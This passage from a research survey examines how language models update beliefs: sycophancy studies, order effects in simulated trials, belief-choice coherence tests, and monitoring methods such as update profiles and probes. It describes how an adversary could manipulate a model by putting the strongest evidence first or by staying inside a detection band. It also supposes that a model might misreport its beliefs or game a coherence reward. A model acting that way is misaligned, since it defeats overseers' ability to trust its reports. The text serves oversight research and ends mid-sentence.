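Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four much newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They chose multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

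The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as in *BASIL*. But they followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

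The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models in some cases that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false belief about as often either way, which suggests that they were giving it too much weight as evidence rather than flattering the user.

A negotiator could exploit the weight that models give to apparent credibility. The models were especially likely to follow an answer that a lookup tool had returned, and most were nearly as likely to follow it when the user merely said the tool had returned it. A supplier who writes that a bank's system has verified the new account might therefore influence the invoice model almost as much as a real check would. A Bayesian would discount the supplier's claim, because a dishonest supplier would write the same thing.

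Ma, Zou and colleagues' *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that information persuaded models less when it was presented as the user's claim. The researchers gave four small open models a reference note supporting the right answer to a question they had got wrong. Qwen3 8B corrected 53.7% of its mistakes after reading the note, but only 40.0% when the same text began with "I think". The other three models showed the same pattern. This agrees with the order Shapira and colleagues found, since a reference note seems more credible than a user, and a user more credible than a stranger.

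Users also suggested a wrong answer to the same models and asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under this pressure, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading a reference note. Someone who knew only that this model had changed its answer could hardly tell whether evidence or insistence had caused the change. Qwen3 8B gave up only 17.1% of its correct answers under pressure, so a change in its answer would be more informative about the cause.

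Models yield more to some opinions than to others. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) examined how eight models revised their moral judgements when shown an opposing view. All eight updated asymmetrically, mainly when the view was three or more steps from the model's own. An observer who tests a model with mild disagreement could therefore mispredict how it responds to strong disagreement.

### Remedies and their side effects

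Atwell and colleagues first tried correcting the models' stated probabilities afterwards. Adjusting only the priors to match known outcomes increased the Bayesian error, because the posteriors still reflected the old priors. Shifting each posterior by the same amount as its prior, in log odds, reduced the error.

This correction leaves the update unchanged. If the invoice model's prior should have been 0.30 instead of 0.40, the correction lowers its posterior from 0.75 to 0.66. The model still moves by 1.50 in log odds in response to a remark that warranted a move of 0.41. The corrected figures may be more useful to someone making a decision, but the model is as sycophantic as before. The correction also hardly changed the effect of the user's opinion in the experiments.

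They also trained the smallest Llama model in two ways. BayesSFT trained it to repeat its most Bayesian posteriors, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more Bayesian of two candidate answers. Both reduced the Bayesian error and the extra effect of the user, which fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

But after BayesSFT, the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had stopped favouring the user partly because it deferred more to third parties. When the researchers asked for each probability five times, its total movement towards the user's opinion was 0.77, up from 0.51 before training. BayesDPO reduced the total under both methods of measurement. BayesSFT also used the same target answers whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so it trained the model to ignore opinions, including informed ones.

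Other attempts to reduce sycophancy have made models less responsive to good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave way fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected a mistake after reading a reference note fell by 54 points. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct mistakes worked better, but failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

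Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in newer models. On questions where half the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and credible sources.

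These rates count changed answers rather than changes in credence, so a model that started out more confident would have a lower rate even if it updated correctly. They still give users reason for caution, because a model chosen for its independence might also resist good corrections.

### The order of the evidence

Someone trying to persuade a model can choose both what evidence to present and in what order. The order doesn't affect a Bayesian's final beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

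Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trial into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each supported guilt. Another model then played the court, starting from a credence of 0.50 in guilt. It received the evidence over three rounds, and in each round it stated its credence and chose whether to convict. The prosecution condition presented the most incriminating evidence first, and the defence condition reversed the order. The models playing the court were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and two Llama 3 models.

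Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models approximated Bayesian updating well without instructions on how to update. More incriminating evidence generally made them more likely to convict. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' credences correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian posteriors, while the smaller models' were noisier. A moderate correlation still allows large errors in individual cases.

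All the models violated order invariance, convicting more often in the prosecution condition even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule. Only the third round tests order invariance properly, because by then both courts have heard all the evidence. In the first round, GPT-5, told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases in the prosecution condition and 22% in the defence condition, but a Bayesian's verdicts would also differ there because the two courts had heard different evidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models give too little weight to later, weaker evidence when it conflicts with a view they have already formed.

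An overseer who knows the order of the documents can predict the direction of this error. A negotiator can exploit the error by presenting the strongest points first. A user who wants a fair assessment could run the model again with the documents in reverse order and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning.

### Grether's two weights

Economists know the earlier equation for misweighted priors as Grether's rule. In odds form, it is

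posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^s

Here a is the weight on the prior and s is the update slope. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. The table applies the rule to the original invoice example, with a prior of 0.30 and a likelihood ratio of 6.

| Weight on prior, a | Weight on evidence, s | Posterior | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | Bayesian |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | neglects the base rate |
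| 1.5 | 1 | 0.63 | exaggerates the prior |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | under-reacts to evidence |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | over-reacts to evidence |

The weight on the prior (a) can produce an order effect, because each posterior becomes the prior for the next update. The weight on evidence (s) cannot do this by itself, since it applies equally to early and late evidence. Suppose a model with a = 1.5 and s = 1 starts at a 0.50 probability of fraud and receives two pieces of evidence, one for fraud and one against, each with a likelihood ratio of 6 in its own direction. A Bayesian would return to 0.50, but this model ends at 0.71 if the evidence for fraud comes first and at 0.29 if it comes second. An observer who fitted only a slope would treat this difference as noise.

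Cheng and colleagues also put the rule and its weights into the prompt to test whether models could imitate a particular kind of person. When the weights were set to represent over-reaction (a = 1, s = 2), all six models convicted more often in the first round of the defence condition than when told to follow Bayes' rule. GPT-5's conviction rate rose from 22% to 40%, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 12% to 41%. The researchers conclude that large models can follow the rule but small ones cannot do so consistently.

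Verdicts are a weak test of this. Starting from 0.50, doubling the weight of the evidence makes a credence more extreme but never moves it across 0.50. A court that convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not would therefore reach the same verdicts under Bayes' rule as with the doubled weight. The increase makes sense if the models required a higher standard of proof. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a credence of 0.80 under Bayes' rule and 0.94 with the weight doubled (s = 2), and only 0.94 would meet a standard of 0.90.

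Models' credences provide a more direct test of whether they follow an updating rule given in a prompt. When the rule used unusual weights, the credences of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters missed its answer by 32 to 38 percentage points on average. Training the models on a mixture of updating rules reduced the average error to between 26 and 31 points. Overseers shouldn't assume that a model follows Bayes' rule, or any other updating rule, just because it was prompted to.

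Knowing how a listener departs from Bayes' rule can help a persuader. The researchers trained the same three small models to argue for the prosecution, with GPT-5-mini playing courts that followed various rules. Models trained against a mixture of courts later raised the court's credence by an average of 0.44 to 0.46, out of a possible 0.50, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for those trained only against Bayesian courts. Against courts whose weights came from real Old Bailey verdicts, the mixed training helped two of the three models considerably and slightly hurt the third. A company that lets a model negotiate for it should therefore expect a well-prepared opponent to look for ways the model departs from Bayes' rule.

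### Judging other people's reasoning

Vitali and Banaji give a reason to doubt that overseers can learn how a model updates by asking it what it considers good reasoning. They repeated a 2019 study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, which found that people criticize others for making the same probability judgements they make themselves.

In 840 sessions each, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman, one an airline pilot and the other a flight attendant. GPT-4o's average prior that the man was the pilot was 87%, and Claude's was 93%. The models then learned that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control and gave a new estimate.

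After unrelated trivia questions in the same conversation, the models read about "Person X", who knew that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.15 and Claude's was 1.01, both lower than the 3.29 that people gave in the original study.

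The models had some grounds for their criticism. In the hospital experiment described earlier, they almost always answered that no nurses perform surgery, which would make the man and the woman equally certain to be doctors. But they also nearly always answered that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, which should have made either person certain to be the pilot. Their average posterior was still 4 to 6 percentage points lower when that person was the woman, the same gap they had criticized Person X for.

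Vitali and Banaji consider the objection that the models may have criticised Person X because they inferred prejudice, which would be a judgement about motive rather than probability. They reply that the criticism contradicts the models' own estimates, whatever its cause. The study tested two older models on a socially sensitive subject, so it supports only the narrow conclusion that a model's stated view of good reasoning poorly predicts how it updates.

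A model asked to check a user's estimate may criticize a judgement that it would have made itself. In a negotiation, a purchasing model might write that it treats new and established suppliers alike, yet start with a lower credence that a new supplier is honest. If a transcript shows the invoice model rejecting someone's inference as unfair, an overseer can't conclude that the model avoids that inference itself. The overseer would have to change the relevant detail, such as the supplier's name, and see whether the model's credence changes.

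Stated disapproval did not reliably predict the models' choices either. In a pilot study with pretend money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave each recipient about 15 cents, although it had rated Person X far lower.

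## Whether a model's inferred beliefs predict its actions

A clerk who supervises a model that processes invoices mainly wants to know whether it will hold a payment. The probability the model assigns to fraud helps the clerk predict this only if the model's choices follow from that probability. Researchers can test whether they do by inferring a model's belief from some of its answers and checking how well that belief predicts its other answers.

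### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Some philosophers think that such a test would also settle whether the model has beliefs at all. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take this to mean roughly that the assumption is simpler than other explanations and predicts behaviour accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones. A system could meet this standard whatever its internal workings, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein's standards concern internal representations.

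*AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises the objection that some versions of the view might give beliefs even to a thermometer. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Supposing that a thermometer believes the room is warm doesn't help anyone predict it better. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider the opposite worry about language models, that their behaviour may be too disorganized for beliefs to explain it.

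An overseer can use interpretationism without accepting it. If attributing beliefs is worthwhile only when it predicts behaviour well, researchers can measure how accurate the predictions are and how well they hold in new situations.

### One number behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They asked nine models, released between 2024 and 2026, 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains:

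- in kidney-disease screening, whether a patient from a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, whether a certain player is a werewolf, given the transcript so far
- in social-science forecasting, whether the first of two versions of a survey experiment produced a higher average response than the second.

Three of the questions asked how likely this was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to recommend screening. Twelve of these presented four decision thresholds in three framings. For a threshold of one third, for example, the framings might be a rule to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, and a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses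 1 if not. Anyone maximizing expected value would act at the same credence in all three. The models had instructions to reason in writing before each answer.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, the probability that the model acts is

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit means the log odds of a probability. β is how sharply the choice responds to the belief. Together, the two parameters fix the threshold, which is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. Its log odds are −α / β. The number the model states when asked for a probability is treated as a noisy reading of z, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale.

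Suppose the invoice model has an α of −1.62 and a β of 4 for holding payments, so its threshold is 0.60. It would hold the payment 90% of the time at a credence of 0.72, but only about 17% of the time at a credence of 0.50. With the same threshold and a β of 0.5, it would hold the payment 57% of the time at a credence of 0.72 and 45% of the time at 0.50, so knowing its credence would hardly help predict whether it holds the payment.

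The test requires β to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes action more likely. Without restrictions like this, any set of 16 answers could pass, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode them.

They estimated the parameters from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions rank two cases in the right order (guessing would score 0.5). For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices still tended to follow the inferred belief, but loosely, whereas the strongest models behaved almost as if they applied a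 fixed threshold to it.

Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible response curve did not noticeably improve the predictions. The scores may slightly overstate how well some of the weaker models did, because the researchers dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the GPT-5.6 models.

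### New framings and new domains

These results alone don't establish that z is a belief. Someone who knew only a patient's age and medical history could probably predict many of the screening decisions without considering the model's beliefs. But a rule based on age wouldn't help predict actions in Werewolf, so it matters whether predictions from z carry over to other subjects.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder used a version of the equation with the same α and β for every framing:

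logit P(act) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as one third for the bet described above. An observer who has estimated α and β from other framings can predict how the model will bet without having seen it bet. The researchers also estimated the parameters in two domains and predicted decisions in the third.

For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new. They ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were significantly worse in new settings than when the observer had already seen decisions of the same kind. An overseer may therefore need to test a capable model on only some kinds of decision, while a weaker model needs testing in each setting. Update slopes generalize much less well, since the same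 model families under-reacted in one study and over-reacted in another.

### Stated probabilities and shifted thresholds

For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if a belief inferred from all the other answers had a concordance of 0.90 and a stated probability had 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. Overseers of capable models can therefore get most of the benefit by asking for one probability.

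A stated probability can be a good measurement even if the model's choices don't match it. Suppose the invoice model gives a 0.40 probability of fraud but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the invoice is fraudulent and loses 1 if not. The bet is favourable at any probability above one third, so the refusal seems inconsistent with the stated 0.40. An observer can still predict the refusal if the model consistently refuses such bets until its probability reaches 0.50 and the observer has measured this threshold.

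Smolin and Wilder found shifts of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. They also note that reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they illustrate, came closest to following its instructions and showed little effect of framing. An observer could predict its actions fairly well without measuring its thresholds, by assuming that it follows its instructions.

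### How reasoning moves the belief

Two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs about the same case because they reason differently. To measure this, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without committing to a number. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then continued each one five times, getting a probability each time, for a total of 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

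Typically, about half of the variance in the model's stated probabilities within a case came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing. If its stated probabilities for one invoice had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an observer who knew the average for the piece of reasoning the model was continuing would still face a standard deviation of about 7 points.

Every run had the same information about the case, so none of this variation comes from new evidence. An observer who forecasts the model's credence from the evidence alone would see the variation as noise, no matter how well they knew the update slope.

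The researchers then used answers from one run to predict answers from another. These predictions were still useful, which suggests that runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but predictions based on answers from the same run were usually better, sometimes much better. Asking a fresh copy of the invoice model is therefore informative, but less so than asking the copy doing the work. Neither of the two models tested was among the strongest, which might behave differently.

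### When a stated probability cannot be the belief behind a choice

Smolin and Wilder look for the belief that best fits a model's answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues instead test whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), they assume only that the model is roughly rational, meaning that it tends to choose actions with higher expected value, judged by its own beliefs and values, but may do so imperfectly or with some randomness. The observer doesn't need to know what the model values.

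If the stated probability is the real belief, it must meet two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that once an observer knows the stated probability, the model's choice should reveal nothing more about the truth. Suppose the invoice model gives 100 invoices a 0.40 probability of fraud and holds half of them. Later, 30 of the held invoices and 10 of the others turn out to be fraudulent. The stated probability was right on average, but knowing which invoices the model held would have helped an observer predict which were fraudulent. A roughly rational agent that believed each invoice had exactly a 0.40 probability of fraud would produce this pattern only by chance.

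The second condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability of a disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient has it. The models in this study could diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide, so the test has to allow for more than two actions. For any stated probability p and any higher one p′,

Σ q(p) × d ≤ Σ q(p′) × d

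The sum runs over the actions, where q is the probability that the model chooses an action and d is how much more that action is worth if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. Since the model's preferences are unknown, the test searches for any set of values, not all equal, that satisfies the inequality, and the model fails only if no such set exists.

An agent that made its choices and stated its probabilities at random could meet the first condition, so the second is also needed. The researchers prove that if both conditions hold, some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave exactly as the model does. This doesn't prove that the model is such an agent, because a sophisticated model could meet both conditions while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

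The study covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 patient descriptions for each and five repetitions. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test, though by different amounts. The table shows how much adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the disease.

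| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval | Conditions with clear monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability lowered the squared error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction also varied by disease, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever, so a model's result on one subject is a poor guide to how fully it reports its beliefs on others.

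The models did better on monotonicity, which requires that their choices never move in the wrong direction. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with monotonicity, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed. Telling the models they would be scored by squared error changed Llama's stated probabilities by about 22 percentage points, but those of GPT-5 with high reasoning by only 7.

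A model can violate sufficiency without concealing what it knows. If its belief varies from one conversation to the next, a choice made in a second conversation partly reflects a new belief. Combining that choice with the probability from the first conversation would improve predictions even if the model reported its belief honestly both times. Smolin and Wilder ran a related test on beliefs inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the choices added little information about the truth, with an average violation below 5% on a different scale.

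### Predictable choices without Bayesian updates

The two studies are direct evidence that the choices of more capable models follow more closely from a single belief. But Smolin and Wilder measured coherence by how well one answer predicts another, so in their study coherence and predictability are nearly the same thing and were almost certain to rise together. Imran and colleagues measured coherence separately, as agreement with Bayes' rule, and found that it also rose with capability, but they tested older and smaller models that answered immediately. Neither study compared Bayesian updating and the predictability of choices in the same models.

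Smolin and Wilder's test also provides little information about how models respond to new evidence. If the invoice model under-reacts to the changed bank details and its credence stops at 0.50, all 16 of its answers could still fit that credence, and it would look perfectly coherent. An observer who asked for the model's credence after it saw the details could predict its choice, but an observer who relied on applying Bayes' rule to the details might predict wrongly.

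Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence. A model that gave consistent answers but never changed them could do well on Smolin and Wilder's test without meeting Helton's condition for having beliefs.

Another test in Yamin and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring updating. They asked models for the probability of a disease, then for its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value. This tests the martingale property on hypothetical evidence.

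Suppose the invoice model expected its credence to rise to only 0.50 if it found changed bank details. Its expected credence would then be 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.245, which is inconsistent with its present credence of 0.30.

The models were typically much less consistent than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was reliably the best. Models that did well on the tests of choice were not necessarily consistent. Some of the inconsistency may come from asking the questions in separate prompts. Still, a model's stated probabilities can predict its choices well even if they don't fit together as Bayes' rule requires. This counts against the strongest form of the claim about oversight, that a model must be Bayesian for its choices to be predictable.

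It is less clear how much of this predictability a person could use. The observer in Smolin and Wilder's study is a statistical model fitted to roughly 320 cases per domain, with 16 answers to each, and it lacks the expectations people form from dealing with other people. The tasks were also simple, each with one true-or-false unknown and one decision. Deciding whether to hold a payment fits this pattern, but a long negotiation with a supplier does not. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether inferred beliefs predict behaviour in other kinds of task.

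### Why the games looked so different

Sobotka and colleagues found that the best response to a model's own decoded belief would have done better than its actual play in about 95% of matrix games. This can be consistent with the close link between belief and choice in Smolin and Wilder's study, because a model's beliefs can predict its choices even when those choices are not good ones.

If paying a fraudulent invoice costs four times as much as delaying a genuine one, the invoice model should hold any payment for which its credence in fraud exceeds 0.20. If it actually holds payments only above 0.60, an observer fitted to its choices will predict them well, but the model will make the wrong choice whenever its credence is between 0.20 and 0.60. At 0.30, for example, the expected cost is 1.2 for paying and 0.7 for holding, where 1 is the cost of delaying a genuine invoice.

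A model's preference for a particular letter affects the two studies differently. In Smolin and Wilder's yes-or-no decisions, option A was always the action that a higher belief favoured. A model biased towards the letter A would therefore appear to have a lower threshold for choosing it, which the fitted observer would take into account. In the matrix games, the better action was sometimes A and sometimes B, so the same bias lowered the model's score.

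The payoffs also changed from game to game, so a strong belief that the opponent would play A could favour different actions in different games. Across games, the correlation between the decoded belief and the move was below 0.15 for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Sobotka and colleagues explain that even optimal play would bring this correlation close to zero, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the models ignored their beliefs. To predict a move, though, an observer would have to combine the belief with that game's payoffs.

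Reasoning may account for some of the remaining difference. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but the models had to reply with a single letter in the games, while Smolin and Wilder had them reason first. GPT-5.4 mini, which also played without reasoning, preferred B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before choosing and mostly had no such preference. Claude stated its belief about the opponent in its written reasoning, which may have made that belief easier to act on.

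The two studies infer beliefs from different evidence. The probes in the games could pick up information that never affected the model's moves. Smolin and Wilder infer z from the model's statements and choices, so information the model never uses has no effect on z. An overseer might therefore prefer the probe for finding out what a model could infer, but may do better with the model's previous answers when predicting its next choice.

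## What overseers and designers can do

An overseer who finds that a model departs from Bayes' rule can measure the departure and allow for it. A developer can also retrain the model, leave the updating to separate software, or make the model's beliefs easier to inspect. Measuring requires only the model's answers, so even a company that rents the model can do it, but retraining the model or reading its activations requires the weights.

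### Fitting the observer to the model

An update profile records how a model responds to evidence under fixed conditions. To build one, an overseer needs cases with known likelihoods, such as past invoices for which company records give the likelihood ratio of each clue. The overseer measures the model's credence with and without the clue, then fits a line that predicts the observed updates from the expected ones. The profile consists of the line's slope, called the update slope, and the spread of the observed updates around the line.

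Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the standard deviation of the remaining errors is 0.4 in log odds. The invoice model has a credence of 0.20 in fraud and is about to read a document with a likelihood ratio of 10.

1. The prior log odds are log(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39.
2. The expected update is log 10 = 2.30, so the fitted observer forecasts an update of 0.6 × 2.30 = 1.38.
3. The forecast log odds are therefore about zero, which is a credence of 0.50.
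4. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.78. The band runs from −0.79 to 0.78 in log odds, or from 0.31 to 0.69 in credence.

Bayes' rule gives 0.71, which is outside the band. If the model answered 0.71, it would be right, but the overseer should still find out why it did so, because it gives an answer that high only about 1% of the time. Perhaps someone switched on reasoning, the provider replaced the model with a newer version, or the model found a second clue that the overseer doesn't know about.

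Most flags will be false alarms if the model rarely changes, since a 95% band flags 50 of every 1,000 normal updates. A band of three standard deviations flags only about 3, but its upper limit is 0.77, so it would miss the 0.71. An overseer also learns little from a single update when the evidence is weak. For a likelihood ratio of 2, slopes of 0.6 and 1 give forecasts only 0.28 apart in log odds. The overseer would need to average the errors of at least eight such updates to have an even chance of noticing the difference.

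Measuring one profile doesn't take many cases. The standard error of the slope is roughly σ / √(n × M), where n is the number of cases. With σ = 0.4 and M = 4, a hundred cases give a standard error of 0.02, and 25 give 0.04. Covering every profile is harder. Five topics, two reasoning settings and three context lengths make 30 combinations, or 3,000 cases at a hundred each, and few subjects have that many cases with known likelihoods.

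A profile no longer applies when any of these conditions changes. Switching reasoning on or off can change the slope completely, as in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, and the slope can fall during a long task, as in Sobotka and colleagues' games. A new topic or model version also requires a new profile. Because providers sometimes change a model without notice, an overseer can rerun the same 25 cases every week. That many cases is enough to tell a slope of 0.6 from a slope of 1.

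The evidence for this approach is indirect. Smolin and Wilder's fitted observer predicted choices in cases it had not been fitted to, but it used the model's other answers to do so. An update profile has to predict the model's belief from the evidence the model receives. Imran and colleagues measured slopes but did not use them to flag unusual updates.

The main objection is that a model can stay inside its band and still be wrong. If the threshold for holding a payment is between 0.50 and 0.71, the invoice model, at its forecast credence of 0.50, would approve a payment that it should hold. The overseer can correct for the slope by dividing the observed update by 0.6, but this also magnifies the noise, to 0.67 in log odds. A clerk who infers a likelihood ratio of 10 from one update can therefore be confident only that the true ratio is between about 2.7 and 37. A dishonest supplier who knows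 the band could also push the model's log odds 0.7 in either direction without raising a flag.

### Training the model to update better

Designers can also try to remove the error by retraining the model, instead of allowing for it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tried this with a simulated flight-booking assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, each at one of five levels, which gives 624 possible users after excluding the user with no preferences. A small program can therefore apply Bayes' rule exactly, by treating all 624 as equally likely at first and ruling out those who would have chosen differently.

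The researchers used this program, the Bayesian Assistant, to generate ten conversations for each user, 6,240 in all. They then trained three open models from 2024 to reproduce its recommendations. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end processors. They trained other copies of the models on the recommendations of an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted.

The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. The models trained only on flights.

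| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | none | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | none | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | none | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
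| | Bayesian Assistant | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian Assistant scored 81% on the flight task, where random guessing would score 33%. Although it was often wrong in early rounds, the models learned more from its guesses than from the correct answers. One likely reason is that its guesses depend only on information the model has also seen, whereas nobody can work out the correct answer from a single earlier choice.

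Qiu and colleagues then had 500 people act as users. Only the trained models improved from round to round, although the original models did well from the start because most people have predictable tastes, such as wanting cheap flights. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also did better than the Assistant itself. It assumes that people always choose according to their preferences, and the participants often didn't.

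The same assumption limits what the training can teach. Each choice either rules out a possible user or does not, so the models never practised weighing a clue such as the changed bank details, which favours fraud by 6 to 1 but does not prove it. The researchers also leave open whether the method would help larger models or models trained to reason at length.

An overseer needs to know whether a retrained model also reports its beliefs better. Qiu and colleagues tested this by asking the models, in a side branch of the conversation, questions such as how much the user cared about price, and calculating which flight the stated beliefs implied. With training, the implied recommendations improved from 48% to 72% correct for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. Qwen's improved only from 34% to 36%, although its actual recommendations improved from 37% to 68%. An overseer who judged Qwen by its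 stated beliefs would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

The two versions of Gemma that Tsvilodub and colleagues compared come from this study. This study's researchers could not tell from probes alone whether a decoded belief caused the recommendations, so they altered the belief. They averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the Bayesian Assistant held a strong belief, such as that the user wanted cheap flights, and mixed this average into Gemma's activations across 33 tokens and eight layers. They scored whether the model changed its recommendation when the new belief implied a different one and kept it otherwise. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77%, while the version trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

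Altering one token in one layer had no effect, which suggests that the model spreads the information widely. In the last layers, probes could still detect the belief, but changing it there no longer changed the answer. A developer who builds a monitor on a probe should therefore test the layer that the probe uses.

Training also made the mistakes easier to predict. When the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant recommended something different from the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Assistant's last choice 17%. For the version trained on correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

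A developer might prefer to reward a coherence score directly, since the model then doesn't need an ideal Bayesian to copy. But a model could earn the reward just by learning to report numbers that fit together. Suppose the invoice model has a prior of 0.30 and ends at 0.50. If it reports a likelihood ratio of 2.33, its answers satisfy Bayes' rule, even though the true ratio is 6. It could also report the correct posterior of 0.72 but still approve payments as if its credence were 0.50. The Qwen result shows that training can improve choices without improving reports, and a coherence score does not prevent the reverse.

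Other scores have similar loopholes. A model that never updates its beliefs has a perfect Martingale Score, and Kim and colleagues' self-consistency loss made models steadier without always making them better calibrated. Developers who train on such a score should hold out another test, such as accuracy on cases with known outcomes or whether choices follow from stated probabilities. They should also test how the model responds to other sources of evidence, because some remedies for sycophancy made models less likely to accept good corrections.

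### Moving the updating outside the model

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the language model as it is and applying Bayes' rule in the controller, the software that decides which model or tool to call next and when to stop. The controller treats each model's output as noisy evidence. This is a position paper and reports no experiments.

Their main example is a system that writes a Python function. The controller keeps a credence that the code will pass all its tests. After each message from a model or tool, it updates by

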